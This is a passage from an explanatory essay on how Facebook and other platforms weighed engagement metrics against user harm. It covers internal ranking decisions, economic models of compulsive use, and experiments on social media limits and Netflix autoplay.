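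Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for political and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend it to other subjects. She wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing the idea but doubted that Facebook could apply it broadly. She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

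Meaningful social interactions (MSI) was meant to measure how well the feed served people. By April 2020, staff had spent more than a year documenting cases in which higher MSI meant the feed was serving people worse, but any fix still had to leave the metric largely intact.

Facebook went further in August 2021, announcing that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood of comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, by then the vice president in charge of ranking, said the company had decided that the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines the later changes, which reduced how much news people saw.

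Some fixes failed for technical reasons. When the software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's ranking score. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

### The angry reaction

In 2017, Facebook gave each reaction emoji, including the angry face, the value of five likes. Using one took slightly more effort than pressing Like and suggested a stronger response. A staff member warned early on that the weighting might favour controversial posts. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised Merrill and Oremus for making the choice sound sinister, and stressed that engineers had to give the new signals some value. Love and anger had the same value, so Facebook was rewarding strong reactions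 in general, and angry posts benefited too.

In 2018 Facebook cut the value of every reaction to four likes. The following year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and false health claims. Staff proposed cutting the value of the angry reaction alone in July 2019 and again later that year, but managers kept the values equal. One employee wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, meaning caution about valuing some emotions less than others.

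In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, after research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. That autumn it cut the weight of anger to zero and raised love and sadness to two likes. The July proposal mentions discussing with communications staff whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so public relations had some part in the choice.

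Data scientists then found that users were seeing less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook hadn't changed. So Facebook could have made this fix earlier without losing engagement. The delay doesn't fit the idea that the company kept harmful features only when they raised its metrics. A company can also keep a harmful feature because it is cautious, its staff disagree or it makes decisions slowly.

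The angry reaction also mattered less than its fame suggests. People used it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion uses of love and 63 billion likes. Setting its weight to zero in the example above takes only 150 points from the argument, which still beats the photo by 1,210 to 400. The photo then wins only if the people arguing are all strangers, which lowers the argument's total to 363. Most of the argument's points come from long comments, which earn 30 each whether they are kind or furious.

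### The "bad for the world" experiment

In November 2020, a team at Facebook shared with colleagues on the company's internal network the results of several tests it called "P(Bad for the World)" (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*).

The team first asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that many people had seen. The team then used the answers to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to predict the probability that users would consider other posts bad for the world. The P in the name stands for this probability. The team then tested a version of the News Feed that ranked posts lower if they had a high predicted probability.

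The classifier reduced the amount of objectionable material people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team wrote in its summary that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," and gave the decrease as its reason for trying something else.

The team then applied a weaker demotion to more posts. This left more objectionable material in people's feeds than the strong version had, but did not reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved the weaker version.

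The team had measured both the harm and the visits, and by its own account it abandoned the stronger version because it reduced visits. The reason for the choice is therefore clearer than it often is in an ordinary A/B test. At least in this case, Facebook was selecting for return visits, and more of the harmful material remained as a result. It didn't disregard the harm entirely, since the weaker version it chose still demoted some bad posts without reducing visits.

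Roose and colleagues don't give the size of the fall in visits, so we don't know how large a loss led Facebook to reject the strong version. People may also have called some posts bad for the world because the posts reported bad news, and then visited less because they missed that news. Facebook surveyed people about harm to the world, not about whether they wanted to be on Facebook, so the lost visits could have been ones they valued or would have been glad to lose.

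Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changed the News Feed "solely" because of the impact on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no authority over such decisions. His reply leaves open whether Facebook would reject a change mainly because of its impact on sessions. The summary that Roose and colleagues quote came from the team itself.

Facebook rejected or limited other proposals for reasons that had little to do with engagement. Two people told the reporters that policy executives had vetoed a tool to notify users who had interacted with false news, because it would mostly have notified people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, who ran the division responsible for cleaning up the platform, disputed this and said the tool hadn't worked well enough.

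### How many people had problems with their use

Facebook also studied how its product affected users' lives. For *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Cheng, Burke and Davis, who all worked for the company, surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018 and compared their answers with records of their Facebook activity over the previous four weeks. They counted a person's use as problematic if the person gave at least one qualifying answer about harm and at least one about control.

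| | The question asked about | Answers that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Losing sleep because of Facebook | Very often, always |
| Harm | Damage to relationships | Very much |
| Harm | Effect on work or school performance | Hurts greatly |
| Harm | Effect on life overall | Very negative |
| Control | Control over time spent | Very little or none |
| Control | Worry about missing important posts | Very or extremely concerned |

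The question about sleep, for example, was "How often do you get less sleep than you want because you're using Facebook?" By this definition, 3.1 percent of American users had a problem.

Cheng and colleagues called 3.1 percent an upper bound because other researchers require more symptoms, but compulsive use could be more common than that. Their count leaves out someone who scrolls for an hour every night and regrets it but still sleeps enough, and someone who said Facebook hurt their work "somewhat". The Wall Street Journal's *Is Facebook Bad for You* (2021) reports that, on a looser reading of the results, the researchers estimated that 14 percent of people spent a lot more time on Facebook than they wanted to. That measure is closer to what compulsive use means here.

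The behavioural records complicate the idea that an endless feed traps people. People with problematic use spent 21.6 percent more time on Facebook than similar users, but the share of that time they spent in the News Feed was 7.7 percent lower. Multiplying the two suggests that they still spent about 12 percent more time in the feed. They differed more in messaging, sending 62.7 percent more messages. They also rated their time on Facebook as 9.1 percent more valuable than other people did, and were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts.

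Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether Facebook caused these people's problems. People who had recently been through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use, and loneliness might explain both the messages and the lost sleep.

In 2019 Facebook ran another survey with a broader definition that included guilt, and the estimate rose to 12.5 percent of all users, or more than 360 million people, and about 10 percent in the United States. The *Journal* describes this definition but doesn't quote the questions, so the wording in the table applies only to the 3.1 percent estimate. Because the definition changed, the threefold rise in the American figure isn't evidence that Facebook became harder to resist in that year.

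In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*, Raychoudhury (2021) objected on behalf of Meta, the new name of Facebook's parent company. She wrote that problematic use is not addiction, and that the researchers had made the 2019 definition as broad as possible to learn about every kind of difficulty. She considered it irresponsible to use their result to estimate how many people were affected.

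Raychoudhury was right that the 12.5 percent figure isn't a count of addicts, and the *Journal* had reported that the researchers didn't consider the behaviour a clinical addiction. Guilt is also an imperfect sign of lost control, since people can feel guilty about an evening they freely chose to waste. But someone can use an app against their own wishes without being addicted, so her objection doesn't remove the problem, and Facebook's own researchers had used the survey to estimate how many people were affected. Raychoudhury added that Facebook had published the main study the *Journal* cited, but that was the 2018 survey, and the 12.5 percent figure came from the later one.

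The researchers also asked users what made Facebook hard to put down. Users blamed notifications above all, but also autoplay, especially before bed. In 2018 Facebook added a dashboard that showed people their time on the app, and in 2020 it added a "quiet mode" that muted most notifications, though the researchers complained that it was hard to find in the settings. Facebook let users turn autoplay off but left it on by default. In late 2019 it shut down the team that studied problematic use. Raychoudhury replied that well-being research had continued elsewhere in the company.

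### Whether less time means less interest in engagement

Zuckerberg answered the leaks in October 2021 with a note to employees, which appears in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*. He wrote that Facebook had introduced Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) knowing people would spend less time on the site, because research suggested the change was right for their well-being. He asked whether a company that put profits before people would do that. Daily Maverick reports that he also denied that he made every product decision to maximise interactions.

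Facebook gave up some of the time users spent on it, at least in the short term, and said publicly beforehand that it would. This is good evidence that the company did not simply maximise time spent.

Accepting a loss of minutes is a weaker answer to the charge that Facebook maximised engagement, because engagement also includes comments and return visits. Meaningful social interactions (MSI) was itself a count of interactions, and Facebook introduced it when interactions were falling. The company may simply have decided to measure engagement by comments and daily visitors instead of minutes.

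Facebook's later decisions are better evidence than its announcement. It brought back video in countries where MSI was reducing its daily users, and it rejected the stronger "bad for the world" demotion because people visited less. It did reduce its use of downstream MSI for political and health posts, but Zuckerberg wouldn't extend that change if it materially lowered MSI. Facebook later weakened engagement signals for political posts more generally.

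Facebook (2021) told the Senate in a written answer that its evaluations did not depend on any single metric, and that it would not consider a team successful if its changes raised both engagement and problematic content. The record partly supports this, because staff measured harm and some of their fixes went ahead. But a loss of visits or interactions could be enough to stop a change proposed to reduce harm.

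A rule like that affects which harms remain. Suppose staff find ten harmful features, and removing five of them would not reduce visits, while removing any of the other five would reduce visits by 1%. If the company removes only the first five, every harmful feature left in the product will be one that brings people back. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each decision may look like a reasonable compromise.

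This rule makes compulsive use especially hard to reduce, because a visit counts as a lost session even if the person is relieved not to have made it. But in 2017 an intern at Facebook found that people who kept opening the app for short visits were more likely than others to deactivate their accounts and give spending too much time on Facebook as the reason. Reducing these visits might therefore keep more users in the long run, but a short test would measure only the drop in sessions.

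## Models of engagement that departs from what users want, 2022 to 2024

Facebook's tests could show that a change reduced visits, but not whether people missed the visits they no longer made. Since 2022 researchers have used mathematical models to work out when engagement and benefit to the user rise together, and when one rises at the expense of the other. The two can diverge because people fail to stop when they want to, but they can also diverge for people who stop whenever they like.

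### A user who can't always stop

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform that tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They leave out profit to show that good intentions wouldn't be enough. The people they thank for feedback include Cristos Goodrow, who led YouTube's change to watch time.

The user in their model goes through items such as posts or videos one after another. An item may appeal to the user's impulsive side, which they call system 1. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective side, system 2, decides. Four quantities describe a session:

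| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v* | Average value of an item to system 2, as long as system 2 still wants more |
| *W* | Value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes |
| *q* | Chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more |
| *p* | Chance that an item appeals to system 1, which they call its "moreishness" |

The session begins with the items the user wants. After each one there is a chance of 1 − *q* that system 2 has had enough, so this stretch lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W* more than the alternative. After that, further items are worth nothing to system 2, but the user gets away only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W*. Adding the two stretches together gives

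expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, based on how sessions tend to go. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.3, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0. The user wants ten items, views ten, and gets a net benefit of 3. The platform then tests two changes separately. One makes the content interesting for longer, raising *q* to 10/11, so the user wants eleven items and the benefit rises to 3.3. The other raises *p* to 0.5, which adds one unwanted item, and the benefit falls from 3 to 2. Average session length rises from ten items to eleven in both tests, so a company that logs only session length would count the two changes as equally successful.

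If *v* stays the same, a change makes the user better off only when

(*v* − *W*) × extra wanted items > *W* × extra unwanted items.

With these numbers, a wanted item adds 0.3 and an unwanted one subtracts 1, so the user needs more than three extra wanted items to offset each unwanted one.

Moreish content isn't necessarily bad, because people may also enjoy it. The table compares a feed where only *p* changes with one where value also rises with *p*, following *v* = 1.3 + 0.4*p*.

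| *p* | Length, value fixed | Benefit, value fixed | Length, value rising | Benefit, value rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.8 | stays away | 0 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 0.866 | stays away | 0 | 16.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | stays away | 0 | stays away | 0 |

In the feed where value rises too, the user benefits most at *p* = 0.5. Sessions get longer and better up to that point, then keep getting longer as the benefit shrinks. In both feeds, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit, and a slightly higher setting makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this quitting to going "cold turkey" and point out that a platform measuring only session length would see steady improvement until people left.

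The sudden exit depends on users correctly predicting how much they will overrun. Someone who always expects to look at ten items but looks at fifteen would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off, so a bad arrangement may last longer than the model implies. The model also leaves out habit by assuming that an hour of scrolling today has no effect on how tempting the feed is tomorrow.

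Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that is best for engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, there are only two possible reasons. The engaging content may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, as when a long series of instructional videos covers what one short video could have. The second can happen even without impulsiveness. With *p* set to 0, a session of ten items worth 1.3 each is twice as long as a session of five items worth 1.8 each, but its benefit is 3 instead of 4.

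Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best they could get. For example, if *p* never exceeds 0.05, *v* always lies within 0.01 of 1.3, and the best feed for the user has ten-item sessions, the user loses at most about 0.27 out of a benefit of roughly 3. They call such content "salad", as opposed to junk food. But a platform can't tell from session lengths whether it is serving salad or junk food.

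### Autoplay, breaks and the number of choices

Interface features affect the same quantities in the model. Autoplay raises *p* even if the videos stay the same, because it makes the reflective side less likely to regain control between them. Infinite scroll presumably does the same, and the click it saves might count as a small increase in *v*.

A break reminder has the opposite effect. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as an item with low value and low moreishness that does not satisfy the user's appetite for content. They show that a feed of mixed items behaves as if it had the weighted average of their *p*, *q* and *v*. Suppose that, in feeds where *v* is 2, *q* is 0.9 and *W* is 1, a platform replaces one item in ten with a break that has *p* = 0, *v* = 0 and *q* = 1.

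| | Length without breaks | Length with breaks | Benefit without breaks | Benefit with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very moreish feed (*p* = 0.9) | 19 | 15.4 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Barely moreish feed (*p* = 0.1) | 10.1 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |

In the very moreish feed, breaks cut sessions by a fifth and make the user much better off. In the other feed, they are a nuisance, and sessions get slightly longer only because the breaks take up time. A platform that judges reminders by engagement would therefore tend to reject them in the feeds where they help most. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports testimony that Meta, because of its core metrics, turned down a proposal to make Instagram's break reminder the default.

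The same reasoning suggests ways to test whether a feed keeps people on impulse. If many users leave straight after a break, they had probably been staying on impulse. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish. A platform can also track how many people come back, since long sessions combined with falling visits suggest junk food. Or it can ask people how long they meant to stay and subtract that from how long they stayed. In the model this difference, the overrun, is *p*/(1 − *p*), and researchers have since measured something close to it in experiments.

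Adding choices can also harm users. When a page shows *d* thumbnails, the chance that at least one appeals to system 1 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*, where *p* is the chance that any single thumbnail does. If *p* is 0.1, that chance is 10 percent with one thumbnail and 65 percent with ten. More thumbnails also give the user's reflective side better options, so there is a best number for the user. The number that maximises engagement tends to be higher, but it can also be lower, because users who fear getting drawn in may become pickier about what they start.

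### Popular items, niche items and ordinary choosers

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), by Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, models users with no impulsive side. On every visit, they pick whichever they like best from the recommended items and an outside option, such as doing something else. Most users prefer popular content, while a minority prefer niche content. The platform doesn't know at first which users prefer which, and can learn only from what they choose.

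Choices follow the logit rule, a standard model in economics. A user's utility from an item is a fixed amount *u* plus a random amount that varies from one occasion to the next, and the outside option has a fixed amount of 0. Let *A* be the sum of *e*^*u* over the recommended items, where *e* is about 2.718. Under the usual assumption about the random part, the chance of picking a particular item is its own *e*^*u* divided by 1 + *A*, and

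chance of picking any recommended item (engagement) = *A*/(1 + *A*)

average utility, compared with having no recommendations = ln(1 + *A*).

For a single user, engagement and utility always rise and fall together. But engagement is a probability and can't exceed 1, while utility has no upper limit. Once a user is nearly certain to click, showing them something they like far more barely raises engagement.

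In an illustration with invented numbers, a platform shows two items per visit. A popular item is worth 1 to every user. A niche item is worth 6 to one user in ten and −3 to everyone else.

| What the platform shows | Engagement | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular items to everybody | 0.845 | 1.86 |
| One popular and one niche item to everybody | 0.761 | 1.79 |
| Two popular items to most, two niche items to those who love them | 0.860 | 2.35 |

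A platform that shows everybody popular items is within 2 percent of the best possible engagement, but its users get about 21 percent less utility than they could. The whole loss falls on the 10 percent of users who love niche items. If those users valued niche items at 10 instead of 6, the loss would grow to 32 percent, but the best possible engagement would rise by only about 0.0001, so someone studying the click figures would have little reason to suspect a problem.

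The platform could fix this by identifying the users who love niche items, but this lowers engagement at first, as the middle row shows. In the example, these users pick a niche item 99 percent of the time when it appears beside a popular one, while other users do so about 1 percent of the time. Three visits with mixed recommendations are therefore enough to sort nearly everyone. The platform would then need about 16 further visits from the average user to make up for the lost engagement.

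With mixed recommendations on the first three of 100 visits and matched recommendations on the rest, average engagement would be 0.857 and utility 2.33, both close to the best. If users came only four times, engagement would average 0.786, and the platform would get more engagement by recommending popular items throughout.

Besbes and colleagues find, more generally, that optimising for engagement can significantly reduce users' utility. They propose starting with a mix of popular and niche items. As the platform gives more weight to the future, this policy approaches the best achievable levels of both utility and engagement. It sacrifices little of either because it shows several items at once, so users who dislike a niche item can still pick the popular one next to it.

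*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) similarly predicts, using a model of Netflix, that engagement rises when better recommendations steer people away from a popular default and towards the title that suits them best. If so, a company has a commercial reason to look for niche tastes, though that reason may be weak if most people would have watched the popular title anyway.

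### Why the two explanations need different remedies

Kleinberg and colleagues describe users who keep looking at things they don't want, so their behaviour is a misleading guide to their preferences. In Besbes and colleagues' model, behaviour reflects preferences accurately but in too little detail. A click shows that the user preferred an item to the alternatives, but not by how much.

A feed can disappoint people without anyone using it compulsively. Suppose a survey finds that users of an engagement-ranked feed are less satisfied than they could be. They may be scrolling past the point where they wanted to stop, which is compulsive use. Or they may be stopping when they choose, after an evening of mildly pleasant videos, without having seen the ones they would have loved. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also includes the case of a drawn-out tutorial, which wastes the time even of people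 with perfect self-control.

The remedies can work against each other. More experimentation and better matching help people with niche tastes, but a platform that learns from clicks also gets better at serving what each person finds irresistible. A platform that aims for long-term engagement gains by matching niche users to niche items, but that aim helps less when users are impulsive. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that plans ahead will avoid driving people away, but the longest sessions it can sustain still leave users with no benefit.

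### The objection from revealed preference

Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective side's preferences as the user's actual preferences. An economist might object that people's choices are a better guide to their welfare than what they, or a researcher, think they ought to want. This view is called revealed preference, and economists trace it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Spending an hour on an app means giving up whatever else you could have done with it, while saying in a survey that you would rather have read a book requires no such sacrifice.

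Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions*, argue that this view is an unstated assumption behind engagement metrics. Mark Zuckerberg came close to stating it in a Los Angeles court in February 2026. He said that Instagram is valuable and that this is why "people will want to use it more" (Axios, *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*, 2026). He also called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*). When the opposing lawyer asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive, Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that" (Sentinel Colorado, 2026). In the model's terms, the lawyer was asking whether sessions had grown because of *q* or because of *p*.

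Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, which the host then refills. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that the host would move the bowl out of reach. In the second case, a kind host who goes by the guest's behaviour makes things worse.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan develop the reply in *The Inversion Problem* (2023), a later article with the economist Jens Ludwig. The article describes a "smart" pantry that restocks itself by tracking what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, and so has bought only a few small bags. Because these run out quickly, the pantry orders large ones.

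I think the small bags are the strongest part of the example, because buying them was also a choice. The owner showed one preference in the shop and another in the kitchen. Someone who believes in revealed preference has to say which choice counts, and behaviour alone can't settle that.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that what users want should be defined as what they would choose if they deliberated more, though they concede in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

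They also cite an audit that found Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers allowed for how interesting users found the content. When asked, users valued both groups' posts about equally. People may give the respectable answer to a question about race, but Facebook's friend suggestions, which people respond to more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. This supports the claim that quick and considered behaviour differ, though it doesn't show that the considered choice is always better.

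The objection is much weaker against Besbes and colleagues, who assume that people choose what is best for them. A strict believer in revealed preference could still refuse to add up different people's utility, but anyone who does add it up must accept that counting clicks can miss a large part of the total.

Researchers with good data on choices have sometimes been cautious for this reason. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much engagement Netflix's recommendations add, but makes no precise claim about welfare, because the same choice would have different implications for welfare depending on why the user made it.

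### Extensions and tests, 2025 and 2026

Users might try to train the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) keeps the two systems but lets the reflective side refuse items strategically. Suppose a tempting video holds a user for ten minutes on average and a worthwhile one for four. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will recommend the worthwhile video only if the user opens the tempting one less than 40 percent of the time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so the strategy benefits only users who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes the task much easier, although the designers of infinite scroll had set out to remove effort.

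Recommending only what is good for people can also fail. *Recommendation and Temptation*, by Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), models people as choosing by a weighted mixture of each item's enrichment value and temptation value. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. In the model, the best recommendation leads to the most enrichment after allowing for what the person would otherwise do. That may mean a fairly tempting science programme for someone about to gamble online, and something dull for a student who ought to be revising.

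Anwar and colleagues found that this method beat ranking by clicks or by ratings, both in simulations and with real film ratings from the MovieLens website. But they had to simulate the clicks, and the simulated users behaved as the model assumes. The method works if real users behave the same way, but a trial on a live platform would be needed to show that they do.

Two tests asked real people what they wanted to see. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds, which resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Some of their choices may have reflected what they aspired to read rather than what they would actually read. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants rated finished feeds. They preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes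 48 percent of the time and the baseline feed 29 percent of the time. When they set out their wishes through a structured manual method instead, they preferred the resulting feed 33 percent of the time and the baseline 28 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

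## Experiments on how much use is compulsive, 2022 to 2026

Outside researchers run experiments by paying people to use an app less, giving them software that blocks it, or altering what their browser shows them, because they can't change how Facebook ranks posts or remove infinite scroll from TikTok. These trials are far smaller than a company's A/B tests, but the researchers can ask participants whether they wanted to spend as much time as they did, and see what they do when given a way to stop.

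### Habit and self-control

Economists usually define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today makes people want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use more when the moment comes than they would have chosen beforehand. Either can occur alone. For example, a pianist may practise more the more she has practised, and be happy to do so. Someone can also eat more at weddings than they intended without overeating at one wedding making it harder to resist at the next.

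Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for the two separately in *Digital Addiction* (2021), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2022. In spring 2020 they recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media, and their analysis covers the 1,933 people who stayed to the end. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. They spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The paper calls this social media use, although people also use browsers for other things.

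To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That is about $2.50 for each hour of use avoided. If social media formed no habit, use should have gone straight back up when the payments stopped.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave a randomly chosen 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could extend the limit at once, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Participants earned nothing by setting a limit, and people content with how much they use an app have no reason to restrict their use.

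| Treatment | When | Change in daily use, compared with people who didn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Three weeks of payments | −56 minutes |
| Payment | Next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Payment | Three weeks after that | −12 minutes |
| Limits | First three weeks | −24 minutes |
| Limits | Average over 12 weeks | −22 minutes |
| Limits | Final week | −19 minutes |

Use recovered slowly after the payments ended, which indicates that it was habitual. About 89 percent of participants with the limit-setting tool set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last three weeks. On average they gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, so they wanted protection from their own later choices enough to pay for it.

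Participants also anticipated most of the problem. Those who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, although each survey had just reminded them how much they had been using. They were fairly close to the users Kleinberg and colleagues imagined, who know roughly how much they will exceed their intended use.

### From a 16 percent fall to an estimate of 31 percent

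The study's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, is an estimate from a model of habit. The limits cut use by 16 percent, and the economists then used the model to estimate how much use would fall if self-control problems disappeared permanently.

In the model, each person carries a stock of habit from one three-week period to the next:

next period's habit = *ρ* × (this period's habit + this period's use).

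Each extra minute of habit adds *λ* minutes to use. The slow recovery after the payments reveals both numbers. In the first period after the payments, use was still down by 19 minutes, which is 34 percent of the original 56, so *λ* × *ρ* is about 0.34. In the period after that, people were carrying the effects of both earlier periods, which gives

12 = 0.34 × (19 + *ρ* × 56).

Solving this gives a *ρ* of about 0.29. From unrounded data, Allcott and colleagues got 0.30 for *ρ* and 1.15 for *λ*.

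Now suppose that temptation disappears. The economists assumed that the limits had exactly this effect, so use falls by 24 minutes in the first period. People then begin the next period with a weaker habit and use still less, and so on until the habit settles at a lower level. The total fall is

24.3 / (1 − *λρ*/(1 − *ρ*)) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

and 48 minutes is 31 percent of 153. In the model, then, habit doubles the effect of temptation.

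The limit group's behaviour doesn't fit this very well. With these values, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 33, 38 and then 41 in the following periods, but it shrank a little. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habit responds differently to prices and to self-control tools. If the second explanation is right, the doubling may not apply to self-control, and the best estimate would be closer to the 16 percent they measured directly.

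Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. Many participants could extend their limits, so the limits almost certainly did not remove all temptation. The economists put the strength of temptation at $1.09 an hour, the charge that would reduce use to what people would have chosen in advance. Their alternative methods gave estimates between about $1 and $3. They also excluded people who already used an app to limit their phone use, presumably including some of those who had the most trouble stopping. The estimate rose when they weighted the sample to better match the American population.

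There are also reasons to suspect the opposite. The surveys led participants through choosing an ideal amount of time and encouraged them to set limits to match, and the economists think that offering the tool alone would have had less effect. The model also assumes that what people choose in advance is what they really want. It therefore counts someone as having given in to temptation if they set a half-hour limit on Tuesday, then want longer on Wednesday because a friend has had a baby.

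About half of the time that the limits cut from these six apps went to other apps on the same phone, so total screen time would fall by less than the estimate for the six apps.

### Who the average hides

The 31 percent is a share of minutes, not of people, so it can't be compared with Facebook's survey estimates of how many users had a problem. Those minutes are spread very unevenly across people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. At the start of the experiment, about 42 percent did not want to change their phone use at all, while about 40 percent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

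Using less helped people modestly. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better and felt less distracted. Changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. The limits raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which could also be chance. Both treatments reduced reports of losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended.

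Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year. Estimates of what people gain from a single platform, beyond anything they pay, range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Someone can waste half an hour a day on an app and still value having it, and Allcott and colleagues don't conclude that people would be better off without social media.

The data come from the first months of the pandemic, when 88 percent of participants said they were using their phones more because of it. The participants were adults with an average age of 34. Short videos have become far more common since the experiment. The same experiment might give a higher figure today.

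### Netflix without autoplay

An estimate for a whole app can't show how much any one feature contributes, because it combines the effects of everything from friends' news to notifications. Autoplay is easier to study because Netflix lets customers turn it off. For *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, researchers had 38 American users turn autoplay off and another 38 leave it on for 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023. A browser extension checked that everyone kept to the setting. Participants then asked Netflix for copies of their viewing records, which also covered the six months before the trial.

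In those six months they had watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. People who turned autoplay off watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the group that kept it, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. They also took 24 seconds longer to start the next episode. The time between sessions didn't detectably change, so there was no sign that they came back sooner to make up for the shorter sessions.

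Viewing rose in both groups once the trial began, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose less in the group without autoplay. The trial therefore doesn't show that turning off autoplay cut viewing from 50 minutes a day to 29. The result for session length is easier to interpret, because sessions stayed about the same length with autoplay and got shorter without it.

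The viewing records also include episodes that play while viewers are asleep. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep. With autoplay off, Netflix stops after one episode, so their recorded viewing falls even though they haven't watched any less. Netflix staff reportedly had the same doubt about the company's tests. With only 38 people in each of the study's groups, a few such viewers could noticeably change the result.

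Before the trial, 95 percent of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84 percent thought they watched a reasonable amount. All of them had autoplay on, yet 62 percent disagreed that they liked videos to play automatically. After roughly two weeks without it, about half planned to turn it back on and a third planned to leave it off. One participant wanted it back to avoid leaving a comfortable bed to look for the remote. Another, who planned to leave it off, found that pressing the button three times helped them notice they were on their third episode.

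These answers allow a rough test of whether the extra viewing was compulsive. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive, rather than merely engaging, if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it. By that standard, autoplay was addictive for about a third of the group and a convenience for about half. But participants chose before learning that autoplay came with an extra 21 minutes a day, and some might have chosen differently had they known. The researchers had also screened out anyone who had turned autoplay off in the past, the people most likely to dislike it.

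### Interrupting the scroll

Infinite scroll is harder to test because the big apps don't let users turn it off. Researchers have mostly added interruptions to the endless feed instead.

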